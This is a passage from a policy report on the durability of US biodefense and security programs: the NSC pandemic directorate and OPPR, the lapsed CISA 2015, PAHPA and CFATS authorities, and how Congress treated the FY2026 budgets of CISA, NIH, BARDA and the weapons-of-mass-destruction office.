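The presidency has changed hands five times since 1998, each time to the other party. Four of the new administrations closed or emptied the existing unit within about 16 months. The exception was Biden's, which took office during a pandemic. This pattern fits Lewis's finding that agencies face more risk under a president of the opposing party. But with no same-party handovers for comparison, it is impossible to say whether the unit would have fared better under a successor from the same party.

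### The reorganization of May 2018

Trump kept Obama's directorate through his first year. In April 2017 he appointed Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had led the President's Malaria Initiative under Bush and Obama, to run it. John Bolton became national security adviser a year later and began to streamline the NSC staff. Homeland security adviser Tom Bossert, who had called for a comprehensive biodefense strategy, left the day after Bolton arrived. Ziemer's last day was May 8, 2018, the day Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak, and nobody replaced him.

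In a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, an NSC spokesman said Ziemer had left "on the warmest terms," while a person familiar with the reorganization said "he was basically pushed out." Two members of his team joined a unit responsible for weapons of mass destruction, and another official's position moved to a unit for international organizations. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Patty Murray wrote to Bolton within ten days to object, according to *Warren, Murray Demand Answers on Departure of Top White House Global Health* (2018), from Warren's office.

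The argument revived in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread across the United States. Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, wrote in the Post that closing it had left the structure for coordinating the response unclear. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate from July 2018, replied three days later in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020). He wrote that Bolton had combined three directorates into one for counterproliferation and biodefense, and that the merged directorate was stronger because specialists in related subjects now worked together. He told Lucas that no staff member had lost a position.

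An NSC spokesman claimed more narrowly that the reorganization had eliminated no "director-level positions." On the NSC staff, directors are subject specialists and senior directors head directorates, so the claim can be true even though Ziemer's post, a senior directorship, disappeared.

Both sides had most of their facts right. Morrison focused on the merger of three directorates into one, while Konyndyk was looking at the people working on pandemics, who had gone from one team to several smaller groups, none with a leader who worked only on disease. The Post's fact checker declined to rule for either side, because another office had absorbed the directorate in 2018 but the staff slots had survived. The directorate also lost its leader but apparently kept most of its staff.

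### Biodefense as a branch of weapons policy

Morrison justified the merger by the "obvious overlap" between arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and biodefense. The overlap is real for a smallpox attack, when intelligence officers, weapons specialists and doctors would have to work together, but much weaker for an influenza pandemic, which has no perpetrator to deter or catch. Earlier administrations had presented epidemics as a security threat. This did not prevent the closure, and it helped justify the merger by making it seem reasonable to group the staff who handled epidemics with the staff who handled weapons.

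Critics suspected that Bolton had never accepted the national security label for health. J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS (not the Morrison who ran the merged directorate) wrote that the administration was implicitly rejecting the idea that health security is a true national security priority. Bernard told Roll Call that the problem went beyond one or two biased people, and that the whole system "would prefer to see national security not include public health." In terms of securitization theory, the security staff, whose acceptance mattered most, had only partly accepted the claim. They could take biological weapons seriously and still regard natural outbreaks as another department's job.

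The administration kept working on biodefense after the merger. The merged directorate drafted the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which Congress had required and which was already nine months late that May. A presidential memorandum issued with the strategy put Health Secretary Alex Azar in charge of a cabinet-level steering committee. Morrison says the memorandum finally created "real accountability" in a sprawling system.

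Bernard thought the arrangement was unrealistic, saying that a health secretary ranks well below the secretaries of defense, state and the treasury and could not make them attend regular meetings. Azar delegated the daily work to Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary who had once held Bernard's job in the Bush White House. Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel who advises the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that Kadlec had more influence in that earlier post. In 2015, Larsen had also counted some 60 Senate-confirmed positions with biodefense or outbreak duties and found that nobody worked on those duties full time.

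The administration adopted a government-wide biodefense strategy in the same year that it weakened the staff best placed to make departments follow it, so a new strategy is weak evidence that a program will last.

### Whether the closure harmed the COVID-19 response

Cameron wrote that eliminating the office had "contributed to the federal government's sluggish domestic response." The claim is plausible but unproven. In 2019 the health department ran an exercise, Crimson Contagion, that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China. In the exercise, states competed for scarce equipment and disagreed about social distancing, and federal agencies were unsure who was in charge. These lessons appear not to have reached the top of the administration. A senior White House official who worked only on pandemics might have brought them there, but Roll Call concluded that it was "not clear" a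 dedicated directorate would have done better.

Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was similarly cautious. He told Congress that he would not "necessarily characterize it as a mistake" to close the office, but that it would be nice if it were still there. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that the NSC only advises in such emergencies and that the health department leads. Some of the most damaging failures did occur in the agencies, including the shortage of tests in the first weeks. A coordinating office could only have pressed others to make more tests.

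The nearest comparison is the 2014 Ebola response, in which policy on travelers improved soon after Klain took charge. But Klain had the president's backing in the middle of a crisis, which a standing directorate may not have, and Ebola spreads far less easily than COVID-19. Most of the witnesses also have an interest in the answer, since Cameron built the office, Bolton closed it, and Morrison ran its replacement.

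A president who allowed an office to close can escape much of the blame when nobody can show that the closure caused harm. When asked in March 2020 about the decision to close the office, Trump said, "I don't know anything about it." In April 2024, as a candidate, he told Time magazine that he would probably disband the office Congress had since created, saying it was expensive and pandemics are hard to predict. He had already faced heavy criticism for closing a similar office before a pandemic, so if fear of blame restrained presidents, it should have restrained him.

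### A directorate by decree and an office by law

Biden restored the NSC directorate by executive order on January 20, 2021. Jacobson (2021), in *Biden restores White House office for global health security*, rated this a campaign promise kept and noted that the president did not need Congress's consent. The next president could also close the directorate without that consent.

Congress tried to make the function harder to remove by establishing OPPR as a separate office in the Executive Office of the President. It did so in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, which Murray wrote with Republican senator Richard Burr. According to HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* (2023), the law requires a preparedness report to Congress every two years and a longer-term outlook every five. Biden opened the office in the summer of 2023, gave it the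 duties of the White House COVID-19 and mpox teams, and appointed Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, as its first director.

OPPR is less clearly security-framed than the NSC directorate because its title refers to pandemics rather than defense. But its duties cover all kinds of biological threats, and Friedrichs came to it from the NSC. OPPR handled domestic threats, and the NSC handled global ones.

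The law could not guarantee OPPR money, people or a director:

- **Money.** Congress created the office without a budget. Friedrichs and his colleagues estimated that its assigned duties would cost about $6.8 million, less than 1 percent of what BioShield received for 2026, but Congress never appropriated that sum. It did add money to the budget of the Executive Office of the President, without reserving any of it for OPPR.
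- **People.** The staff were on loan from other agencies, which went on paying their salaries. A new administration could shrink the office by letting the loans end.
- **A director.** Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that a president cannot dismantle what Congress has set up. But he can leave the posts empty, and it is hard to see who could sue to have them filled.

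### How both units emptied in 2025

On the first day of his second term, Trump issued an order on the NSC's structure that gave OPPR's director a seat on the council, but he then left the director's post vacant. Several news outlets reported in February 2025 that Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and experienced biosecurity official, had the job. Parker was actually the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, according to Goodman's early 2025 CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, and a former OPPR leader writing for Think Global Health. Murray objected that the White House had in effect moved a separate office into the NSC, where Congress would have less access to it.

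By the time Parker resigned in July 2025, OPPR had no staff and the last of his own small team had left. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (August 2026) reports that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. Former officials said a small, changing group filled in, including two CIA employees who knew little about the subject, someone from the research organization Rand working part-time, and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

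The office returned as a large Ebola outbreak spread in Congo. In early July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a physician on loan from the health department, to lead OPPR, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Rachel Idowu, a disease specialist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rejoined the NSC as director of bioresponse. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run OPPR alone.

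| Date | OPPR staff | NSC biosecurity staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 at the peak, or more than 20 | Not counted separately | NOTUS, Think Global Health |
| January 2025 | 6 inherited from Biden | Small team inherited from Biden | Think Global Health |
| Early 2025 | 1 | Parker and a small team | Goodman, Think Global Health |
| End of June 2025 | 0 | Parker, team shrinking | Think Global Health |
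| End of July 2025 | 0 | 0 | Think Global Health |
| Late July 2026 | 1 | 1 | NOTUS |

The figures for 2024 may differ because some sources count only the staff at one moment, while others count everyone who served. Three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that as many as 30 people across the White House had worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The two officials of July 2026 were about 7 percent of that number.

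OPPR was created by statute and had a health-oriented name, while the NSC unit had a security name and no statute. Both had no staff by the end of July 2025, so neither the statute nor the security label had kept people in their jobs. The statute did preserve OPPR's legal existence and Congress's right to its reports.

OPPR's small revival may not last. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR director on November 10, 2026, and listed the post of US Coordinator for Global Health Security as vacant. On November 30 the administration named her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Her FDA predecessor's resignation took effect on December 4, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. Neither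 outlet mentioned a successor at OPPR. If Brenner leaves OPPR and no one else has joined since July, the office will be empty again.

### The case for consolidation

There were reasonable arguments for putting the work in one place. Morrison notes that the NSC staff had quadrupled between the Clinton administration and Obama's second term, to nearly 400 people, and that critics in both parties thought it was too large. Having fewer directorates also reduced the layers between a specialist and the president. Raj Panjabi, who led the NSC directorate under Biden, told Goodman that the NSC has a strong policymaking process and a computer system that people outside it sometimes need. He approved of having one person in one office handle work that had been divided between the NSC and OPPR.

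Consolidation also reduces transparency. The public could request OPPR's records under federal law, but a different law shields NSC records from disclosure. If the work moves into the NSC, outside experts and legislators find it harder to notice when that work stops.

The staffing figures support the case for consolidation much better in 2018 than in 2025. Bolton's merger kept most of the specialists, and Morrison could list what they later produced. In 2025 the administration had one senior director in one office, as Panjabi had recommended, but the staff around him left and then he did too. A merger explains why people move between units, but not why nearly all of them leave and almost nobody replaces them for a year.

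The White House said in July 2026 that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. This arrangement resembles Obama's 2009 division of the work among three directorates and is the opposite of the consolidation that Morrison and Panjabi defended.

Some of the work continued after Trump took office. Friedrichs had held calls among the health and agriculture agencies daily when bird flu first appeared in dairy cattle in March 2024, then three times a week, and weekly by the end of Biden's term. Under Trump, some interagency meetings continued about twice a month, according to one of Goodman's sources. OPPR had written a playbook for biological incidents, which passed to the NSC when the office closed. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably consulted the playbook, but the official could not say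 how closely anyone followed it.

### Rules that arrived late

The clearest sign of lost capacity is the delay in issuing rules that Trump himself had ordered. In May 2025 he put a moratorium on dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful to people. He told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue new guidelines, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. The last deadline passed in November 2025. The government's policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the National Institutes of Health announced it on July 28, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It was at least eight months late, and agencies then had up to 120 days to explain how they would apply it.

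Shortly before the release, a former official told NOTUS anonymously that the policies were unfinished because the people working on them at the NSC and the science office "keep turning over." Under Biden, OPPR had helped finish such policies. The turnover explanation comes from only one source, and the new policy was also harder to write than the 2024 policy it replaced, which relied mainly on a list of pathogens. The new one can cover research on any biological agent that might produce specified dangerous results, and some scientists still find it vague. Trump wanted these rules, so hostility to the work cannot explain the delay, though it might explain a canceled vaccine contract.

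The same thing happened with synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers and which an attacker could use to build a pathogen. Trump wanted Biden's 2024 screening policy revised by August 2025. The administration published the revision on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to a Chinese-language summary of reporting in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). A White House official had told The Philadelphia Inquirer in August that Biden's version was inadequate and that the administration was strengthening it.

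The new version is stricter in that it requires researchers with federal funding to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but noted that suppliers need to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them. The administration assigned much of the policy's implementation to the National Institute of Standards and Technology without providing enough money for it.

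Experienced staff are slow to replace. In Government Executive's *Kenneth W. Bernard* (2004), Bernard said he had learned to manage policy across agencies while on Clinton's NSC staff, and that this training is "difficult to do except on the job." When presidents close the unit every few years, fewer people get that training, and those who have it find other work.

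## Security laws that expired: information sharing, pandemic preparedness and chemical plants

The founding laws of CISA and BARDA are permanent, so opponents have to pass a repeal to end either agency. When a law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to pass a renewal to keep it. Expiry dates are therefore useful evidence of whether a defense label can win enough votes to renew a law.

Since 2023, Congress has allowed three security laws to expire. All had been presented wholly or partly as defense measures. No president had turned against any of them, so the lapses are mostly evidence of how Congress treats such laws.

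### A legal shield that lapsed twice

When a company finds an intruder on its network, sharing technical details such as the internet address the attacker used can help others block the same attack. But the company's lawyers may advise against it, because sharing could lead to lawsuits or, among competitors, accusations of collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

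Congress passed the law in December 2015 as part of a year-end spending act. It had a ten-year sunset and was due to expire on September 30, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The law lapsed on October 1, the first day of a government shutdown. When Congress ended the shutdown in November, it revived the law until the end of January 2026 and made the protection retroactive. The law then lapsed again briefly before Congress extended it to September 30, 2026.

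Congress passed the next extension early to avoid a funding fight before the midterm elections, in a stopgap spending act that Trump signed on September 2 and that runs to December 11, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The information-sharing law runs to the same date.

Both lapses began when government funding ran out during disputes over health insurance subsidies and immigration enforcement. The law lapsed because Congress had tied it to spending bills that it then failed to pass on time, not because Congress had rejected it.

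Retroactive protection helps companies that shared data during a lapse, but it comes too late to reassure those that withheld data because they did not know whether Congress would provide it. Still, the damage appears small. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. He also reported fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding rather than the law's uncertain status.

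Renewing the law may be growing more important. Federal News Network reports that industry groups pressed for renewal after hackers attacked water systems in several states in July 2026, and that the Treasury's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws depends on the law's protections.

### Senator Paul's objection

A long renewal of the information sharing law has broad support. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill to extend it through 2035. In the Senate, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it through fiscal 2035. Trump's senior cyber officials have asked for a plain extension, and 35 business associations wrote to Congress in November 2026 to support a ten-year extension, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

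Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has blocked it. He says he would support a long renewal if Congress adopted an amendment he has had ready for more than two years. The amendment would bar the government from "trying to restrict speech by sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" or threatening Facebook in the same way. He is particularly angry that CISA, under Biden, tried to influence what social media companies removed, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

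Paul's case for legislation is stronger than his critics sometimes acknowledge. The Supreme Court did not decide whether these contacts were lawful. The Biden administration denied that CISA's work restricted speech and said the work had ended, and the Trump administration says it has cracked down on such work, but neither policy binds the next president. Paul needs a statute to set a lasting limit, and a popular law that is about to expire gives him a rare chance to get one.

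The best reply from Paul's critics is that he has chosen the wrong law. The law covers technical data about attacks, while he objects to pressure over what people post online. Peters accused him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its abbreviation, but Paul may understand the difference and be using the law as leverage. Two of the renewal bills would eliminate the shared abbreviation by renaming the law, one of them as the "Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act."

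If so, a stronger security argument may not help, because the more urgently other senators want the law renewed, the more Paul can ask for in return. He can also agree that the cyber threat is serious without dropping his objection, which is about free speech.

### How one senator can stop a popular bill

The Senate sends most bills to a committee, whose chairman largely decides which ones it considers. In 2025 Paul canceled a committee meeting at which Peters had expected a renewal to come up. Supporters can try to go around a chairman, but each route has its own difficulty:

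- **Unanimous consent.** The Senate can pass a bill in minutes this way, but any senator can stop it by objecting.
- **A floor vote without the committee.** The majority leader can bring a bill directly to the floor. An opponent can then force two rounds of votes to limit debate, one on whether to take up the bill and one on the bill itself. Each needs 60 votes and can be followed by 30 hours of further debate, so a single bill can take up a week or more.
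- **A larger bill that Congress has to pass.** Negotiators usually avoid adding provisions that the chairman of the responsible committee opposes, since they want the same courtesy for their own committees.

Supporters have chosen the last route, and the House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has enacted every year for decades. The provision would also define artificial intelligence in the law and require the government to be able to share threat data in real time. The Senate's version has no extension, and Starks reports that Paul objected to earlier attempts to add one to the defense bill.

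The renewal has almost no declared opponents, but it became part of a contested defense bill. The House passed the bill by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In July the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to begin debate, voting 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's cost.

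Short extensions have avoided Paul's blockade because they are included in stopgap spending bills, which party leaders negotiate. As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided what would follow the December 11 deadline. The White House had asked for a stopgap through March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, though some Democrats wanted limits on Iran war funding in exchange for their votes. By the first days of December, negotiators were discussing an extension of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. A new stopgap would probably extend the information-sharing law too, as earlier ones did.

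Paul is about to lose the committee chairmanship, his strongest position. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control of the committees on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, cosponsored his plain ten-year extension. Paul can still object to unanimous consent, so supporters will need to get floor time or attach the renewal to a larger bill.

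### Pandemic preparedness since 2023

The 2006 Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act created BARDA and the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) traces the law to the gaps that the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina exposed. The offices are permanent, but Congress authorized many of their programs for only about five years at a time. It renewed the law in 2013 under Obama and in 2019 under Trump, both times after some of the authorizations had run out. The 2019 terms ended in September 2023, and Congress has not renewed them.

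Much of what lapsed only authorized funding, and Congress has kept funding BARDA and the hospital preparedness grants without it. But the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies, companies and the supply chains for medical countermeasures, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Congress also uses renewals to revise a program's duties and demand better reports, and it last renewed this law before COVID-19.

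No single senator caused the pandemic preparedness law to lapse. In 2023 House Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether the renewal should also address drug shortages. Party leaders included a renewal in a large year-end bill in December 2024. After Elon Musk and Trump, then president-elect, attacked the bill, leaders dropped the renewal and most of the other health provisions, which were expendable because the government could stay open without them.

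Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new renewal bill on November 24, 2026. Its title keeps the old initials but replaces "Pandemic and" with "Protecting Americans from." Trahan justified the bill by citing measles, flu, hospitals and local health departments, while Dunn called stronger biodefense "critical to our national security" and mentioned Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia, and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Supporters of either argument can back the bill. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

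### Chemical plants without inspectors

Of the three, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were the most clearly labeled as defense. Congress created the program in 2006 to keep terrorists from releasing, detonating or stealing dangerous chemicals. Plants reported to the government which chemicals they held. CISA, which later took over the program, identified high-risk sites, required each to adopt a security plan, and sent inspectors to check it.

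The program's authority expired in late July 2023. CISA described the effects about four months later in HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*:

- **Inspections.** CISA could no longer inspect any of the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites. It had been making about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of them found security gaps.
- **Terrorist watchlist checks.** CISA had been checking about 300 new names a day against the government's terrorist database. It estimated that 41,000 people had since gained access to dangerous chemicals without a check.
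- **Security plans.** Plants no longer had to maintain the fences, alarms, training and other measures they had adopted under the program.
- **Knowledge of the risk.** CISA lost its current picture of where the chemicals were. It estimated that at least 180 more plants had acquired quantities that needed closer attention.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks* reported slightly different CISA estimates of 36,000 unchecked people and 200 plants, so the figures are rough. They also come from an agency that was asking Congress to restore its program, and they measure activity, not attacks prevented. Most of the unchecked people are presumably ordinary workers and contractors, but companies cannot replace the checks because they have no independent access to the watchlist. At the old rate, CISA would have made about 6,400 inspections between the lapse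 and early December 2026.

CISA can still advise chemical plants through ChemLock, a voluntary program. The Trump administration has proposed phasing out both ChemLock and the inspectors. If it does, renewing the expired law would restore CISA's legal power but not the staff who used it.

To prevent the lapse, the House voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend the program. When senators asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, Paul objected, arguing that Congress should first look for overlap with other federal programs. That was a reasonable concern about a 16-year-old program, but letting it expire was a harmful way to address it. Paul was able to block the bill without chairing the committee; he was then its senior Republican under a Democratic majority. More than three years later, the program remains lapsed, largely because of his objection, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant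 Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

### Votes the label could not schedule

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | Information sharing | Pandemic preparedness | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without authority | About six weeks in 2025 and a few days in 2026 | 38 months so far | 40 months so far |
| What lapsed | Legal protection for companies | Mainly funding authorizations | Power to inspect, check names and require security plans |
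| Practical effect | Small, with some reluctance to start sharing | Main programs continue, with more uncertainty | Mandatory program stopped |
| Main cause | Funding disputes, with Paul blocking a long renewal | Disputes over content and the loss of a year-end deal | Paul's objection to unanimous consent |

The length of a lapse is a poor measure of its harm. The pandemic and chemical laws have been lapsed for almost the same time. An appropriation could keep most pandemic programs going, but it could not give chemical inspectors the right to enter a plant.

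Congress did not vote down any of these laws. Almost nobody opposed renewal when the House voted on the chemical program and a House committee voted on information sharing. These votes are consistent with a defense label attracting support from both parties, but many uncontroversial bills pass by similar margins without one.

Senate procedure explains much of the rest. Senate rules let one senator delay a counterterrorism bill as easily as a parks bill, so Paul's success does not show that security laws are especially weak. Being labeled a security measure also did not make renewal a high enough priority. Senate leaders could have forced a vote on the chemical program in 2023, when it had overwhelming House support, but they did not set aside the floor time.

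The security label does not explain why Congress repeatedly renewed the information-sharing law but not the chemical program, since both had it and Paul had objected to both. One difference is that the information-sharing law expired at the end of a fiscal year, when Congress needed a spending bill anyway, while the chemical program expired in midsummer. Another is that the information-sharing law gives businesses in many industries protection and requires nothing of them in return, while the chemical standards imposed duties on a few thousand sites. Congress also renewed measures without a security label. The stopgap of September 2026 extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under a law on toxic chemicals.

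The lapses partly support the idea that security laws expire when people stop feeling threatened. The chemical program fits best, because it ended after years without a major attack on an American plant. The pandemic law lapsed four months after the federal COVID-19 emergency ended, which suggests that attention can fade quickly. The information-sharing law does not fit, because Congress has left it on short extensions while warnings about cyberattacks have grown more urgent.

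## Comparisons with programs that lacked the defense label or sat in the Pentagon

Congress handled its expiring security laws much as it handles any bill that one senator opposes, and it may treat security budgets like other budgets too. In 2026 CISA kept about 90 percent of its money and BARDA kept all of it, but Congress might have voted the same amounts without the defense label. Other programs faced the same president and legislators in those years, some with a weaker label and some in a different department. Their budgets give a rough idea of what would have happened without the label.

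These programs differ in size, the strength of their founding laws, how many voters and companies would miss them, and whether Trump had a grievance against them. No two differ only in the defense label, so any of these other differences could produce a gap in durability that looks like an effect of the label.

### What Trump requested for 2026 and what Congress enacted

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, justifies its budget to Congress almost entirely on health grounds. Trump asked Congress to cut that budget by about 40 percent, to $27.9 billion, for fiscal 2026. Congress gave NIH $48.7 billion, about $415 million more than the year before, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026).

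The table compares NIH with the security programs, and its last column shows how much of the requested cut Congress granted. Trump wanted to cut about $495 million from CISA, and Congress cut about $300 million, or 60 percent of his request.

| Program | Main justification | 2025 funding | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | Share of requested cut granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Defense | About $2.9 billion | About $2.4 billion (−17%) | $2.605 billion (−10%) | About 60% |
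| ASPR, which contains BARDA | Defense and health | About $3.6 billion | $2.83 billion (−22%) | $3.69 billion (+2%) | None |
| Project BioShield | Defense | $825 million | $725 million (−12%) | $850 million (+3%) | None |
| NIH | Health | About $48.3 billion | $27.9 billion (about −40%) | $48.7 billion (+1%) | None |

ASPR's total includes BioShield, so those two rows overlap. BARDA's own appropriation rose by 3 percent.

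CISA did worse than NIH, the opposite of what we would expect if legislators had protected programs because of a defense label. This fits the two presidencies thesis that presidents get closer to the budgets they request for security agencies. But Congress gave more money to BioShield, which has at least as strong a defense label as CISA, so the label does not distinguish the programs Congress cut from those it spared.

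The 60 percent figure for CISA may overstate its loss. If the agency receives all the money that Congress reallocated from earlier appropriations, Congress granted only about 30 percent of the requested cut, still more than for any other program in the table. The reduction would then be close to the $134 million that Republicans and Democrats had favored, according to MeriTalk.

NIH has advantages unrelated to labels. It pays for research at universities and hospitals in every state, and its budget is almost 19 times CISA's. The cut Trump requested was also so large that legislators may never have taken it seriously. The administration was unhappy with NIH as well as CISA, so its grievances explain less than they might seem to. BioCentury reports that Congress also rejected structural reforms meant to make parts of the "Make America Healthy Again" program permanent. The committee that wrote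 each bill may matter as well, since a generous health bill funded both NIH and ASPR, while CISA's money came from the contested homeland security bill.

NIH survived the 2026 budget without a defense label, so a program did not need the label to survive. But the contrast between NIH and CISA is too weak to show that the label harmed CISA.

Trump's requests did not consistently favor security programs either. He proposed cutting preparedness and response at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by $705 million, or 55 percent, to $588 million, according to ASTHO's *White House Releases Additional FY26 Budget Materials* (2025), a summary by the association of state health officials. That cut was proportionally deeper than his proposed cut to NIH. Grants that help states prepare for emergencies would have fallen from $735 million to $350 million. In the same request, he asked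 for $44 million more for immunization and respiratory diseases and $58 million more for emerging infections.

However, he also proposed eliminating many programs that nobody justifies as defense, including CDC's work on asthma, smoking and diabetes. A supporter of the defense label could say that preparedness at least escaped elimination. The request also moved several programs between agencies, which makes individual budget lines hard to compare.

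### The weapons office that closed

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was the program most like CISA. Congress put the two into law five weeks apart in late 2018, in the same department and under the same president. The office had one of the plainest defense labels of any federal office, and it worked to detect and stop attacks with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. It supplied radiation detectors, trained local police and firefighters, and ran BioWatch, a network of air samplers used to check for germs such as anthrax in large cities.

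In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed to dismantle the office and give its work to other parts of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legislators had to write an exception to a spending rule, dating from fiscal 2007, that bars the department from using its general reorganization power without explicit approval. A narrower exception in fiscal 2022, under Biden, had already let the department rearrange some of the office's functions, so the breakup began before Trump returned.

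By May 2026 the office no longer existed. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that the department had dispersed the office's functions, money and staff, and that a civil service coordinator would oversee the work in place of an assistant secretary. Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security, expects this to significantly reduce the work's influence. But he thinks some of the transfers make sense. Radiation portals, which scan vehicles and cargo, fit the customs agency's work, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already runs much of the department's training.

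The section of the US Code that describes the office still called for an assistant secretary, and Coyle wants Congress to rewrite it. A program can thus remain in law after its own organization is gone, while much of its work continues elsewhere. The budget explanation that accompanied the law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, set aside about $38 million for radiation detection systems at the customs agency. The committee also invited FEMA to recommend "efficiencies or reductions" in the programs it had taken over. Those programs now compete with disaster work for the attention of FEMA's leaders and have no senior official of their own to defend them.

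The administration still regarded biological detection as a security task but did not want this office to do it. Its 2026 health budget proposed a "Biothreat Radar Detection System" at CDC, in collaboration with the National Security Council, that would identify new pathogens within 24 hours.

It then proposed moving the weapons office. The 2027 request, published four weeks before Congress passed the 2026 law, would make the office a distinct unit within CISA, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) puts the transfer at roughly $300 million and hundreds of staff. *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (Alger, 2026) says the reorganization would save $40 million. Congress would have to approve the plan. If it does, CISA will gain money and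 staff but no capacity for its existing work, so comparisons with earlier years should exclude the transfer.

Trump had no public quarrel with the weapons office, yet it closed, while the agency he resents survived. A defense-labeled program can therefore lose without having angered the president. Other differences could explain why CISA fared better:

- **Size.** An opinion article in The Hill that defended the office put its budget at less than 1 percent of the department's. At about $300 million, it was roughly a tenth of CISA's.
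- **Statute.** CISA's founding law is permanent. Congress authorized the weapons office for only five years and then kept it alive through short extensions.
- **Record.** GAO had criticized BioWatch for years, partly because the system could take up to 36 hours to detect an attack.
- **Constituency.** The office worked with local emergency services, but it had far fewer partners than CISA and no supplier as dependent on it as Emergent is on the anthrax vaccine program.

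The article in The Hill warned that cities hosting the 2026 World Cup would be "left scrambling" for tools and expertise if the office closed. Congress approved the closure six weeks before the tournament began. Legislators did not delay it despite the security risk to a specific event with a fixed date, although they may have believed the transferred staff could do the same work.

In the same law, Congress did much more for FEMA, whose largest account pays for disaster relief, than for CISA. In its explanation of the bill, the committee told FEMA not to carry out any plan to eliminate or reorganize itself without an act of Congress. It also added about $36 million to restore positions that FEMA had lost in fiscal 2025. For CISA, the committee provided $20 million to fill critical positions and gave a vaguer instruction to keep "sufficient" staff. When Congress passed the final law in April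 2026, it adopted this explanation except for the parts on immigration enforcement and border security operations.

FEMA has some security duties, including terrorism preparedness grants, but its defense label is the weakest of the three. It still received the firmest protection, and legislators had a direct interest in providing it. FEMA's disaster relief fund received $26.4 billion, and the committee's explanation lists local projects, such as emergency operations centers and storm drains, that individual members secured through the agency. Benefits to members' districts explain the three outcomes better than the programs' labels do, although FEMA's size and the public's experience of disasters also helped protect it.

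### Whether the department matters more than the label

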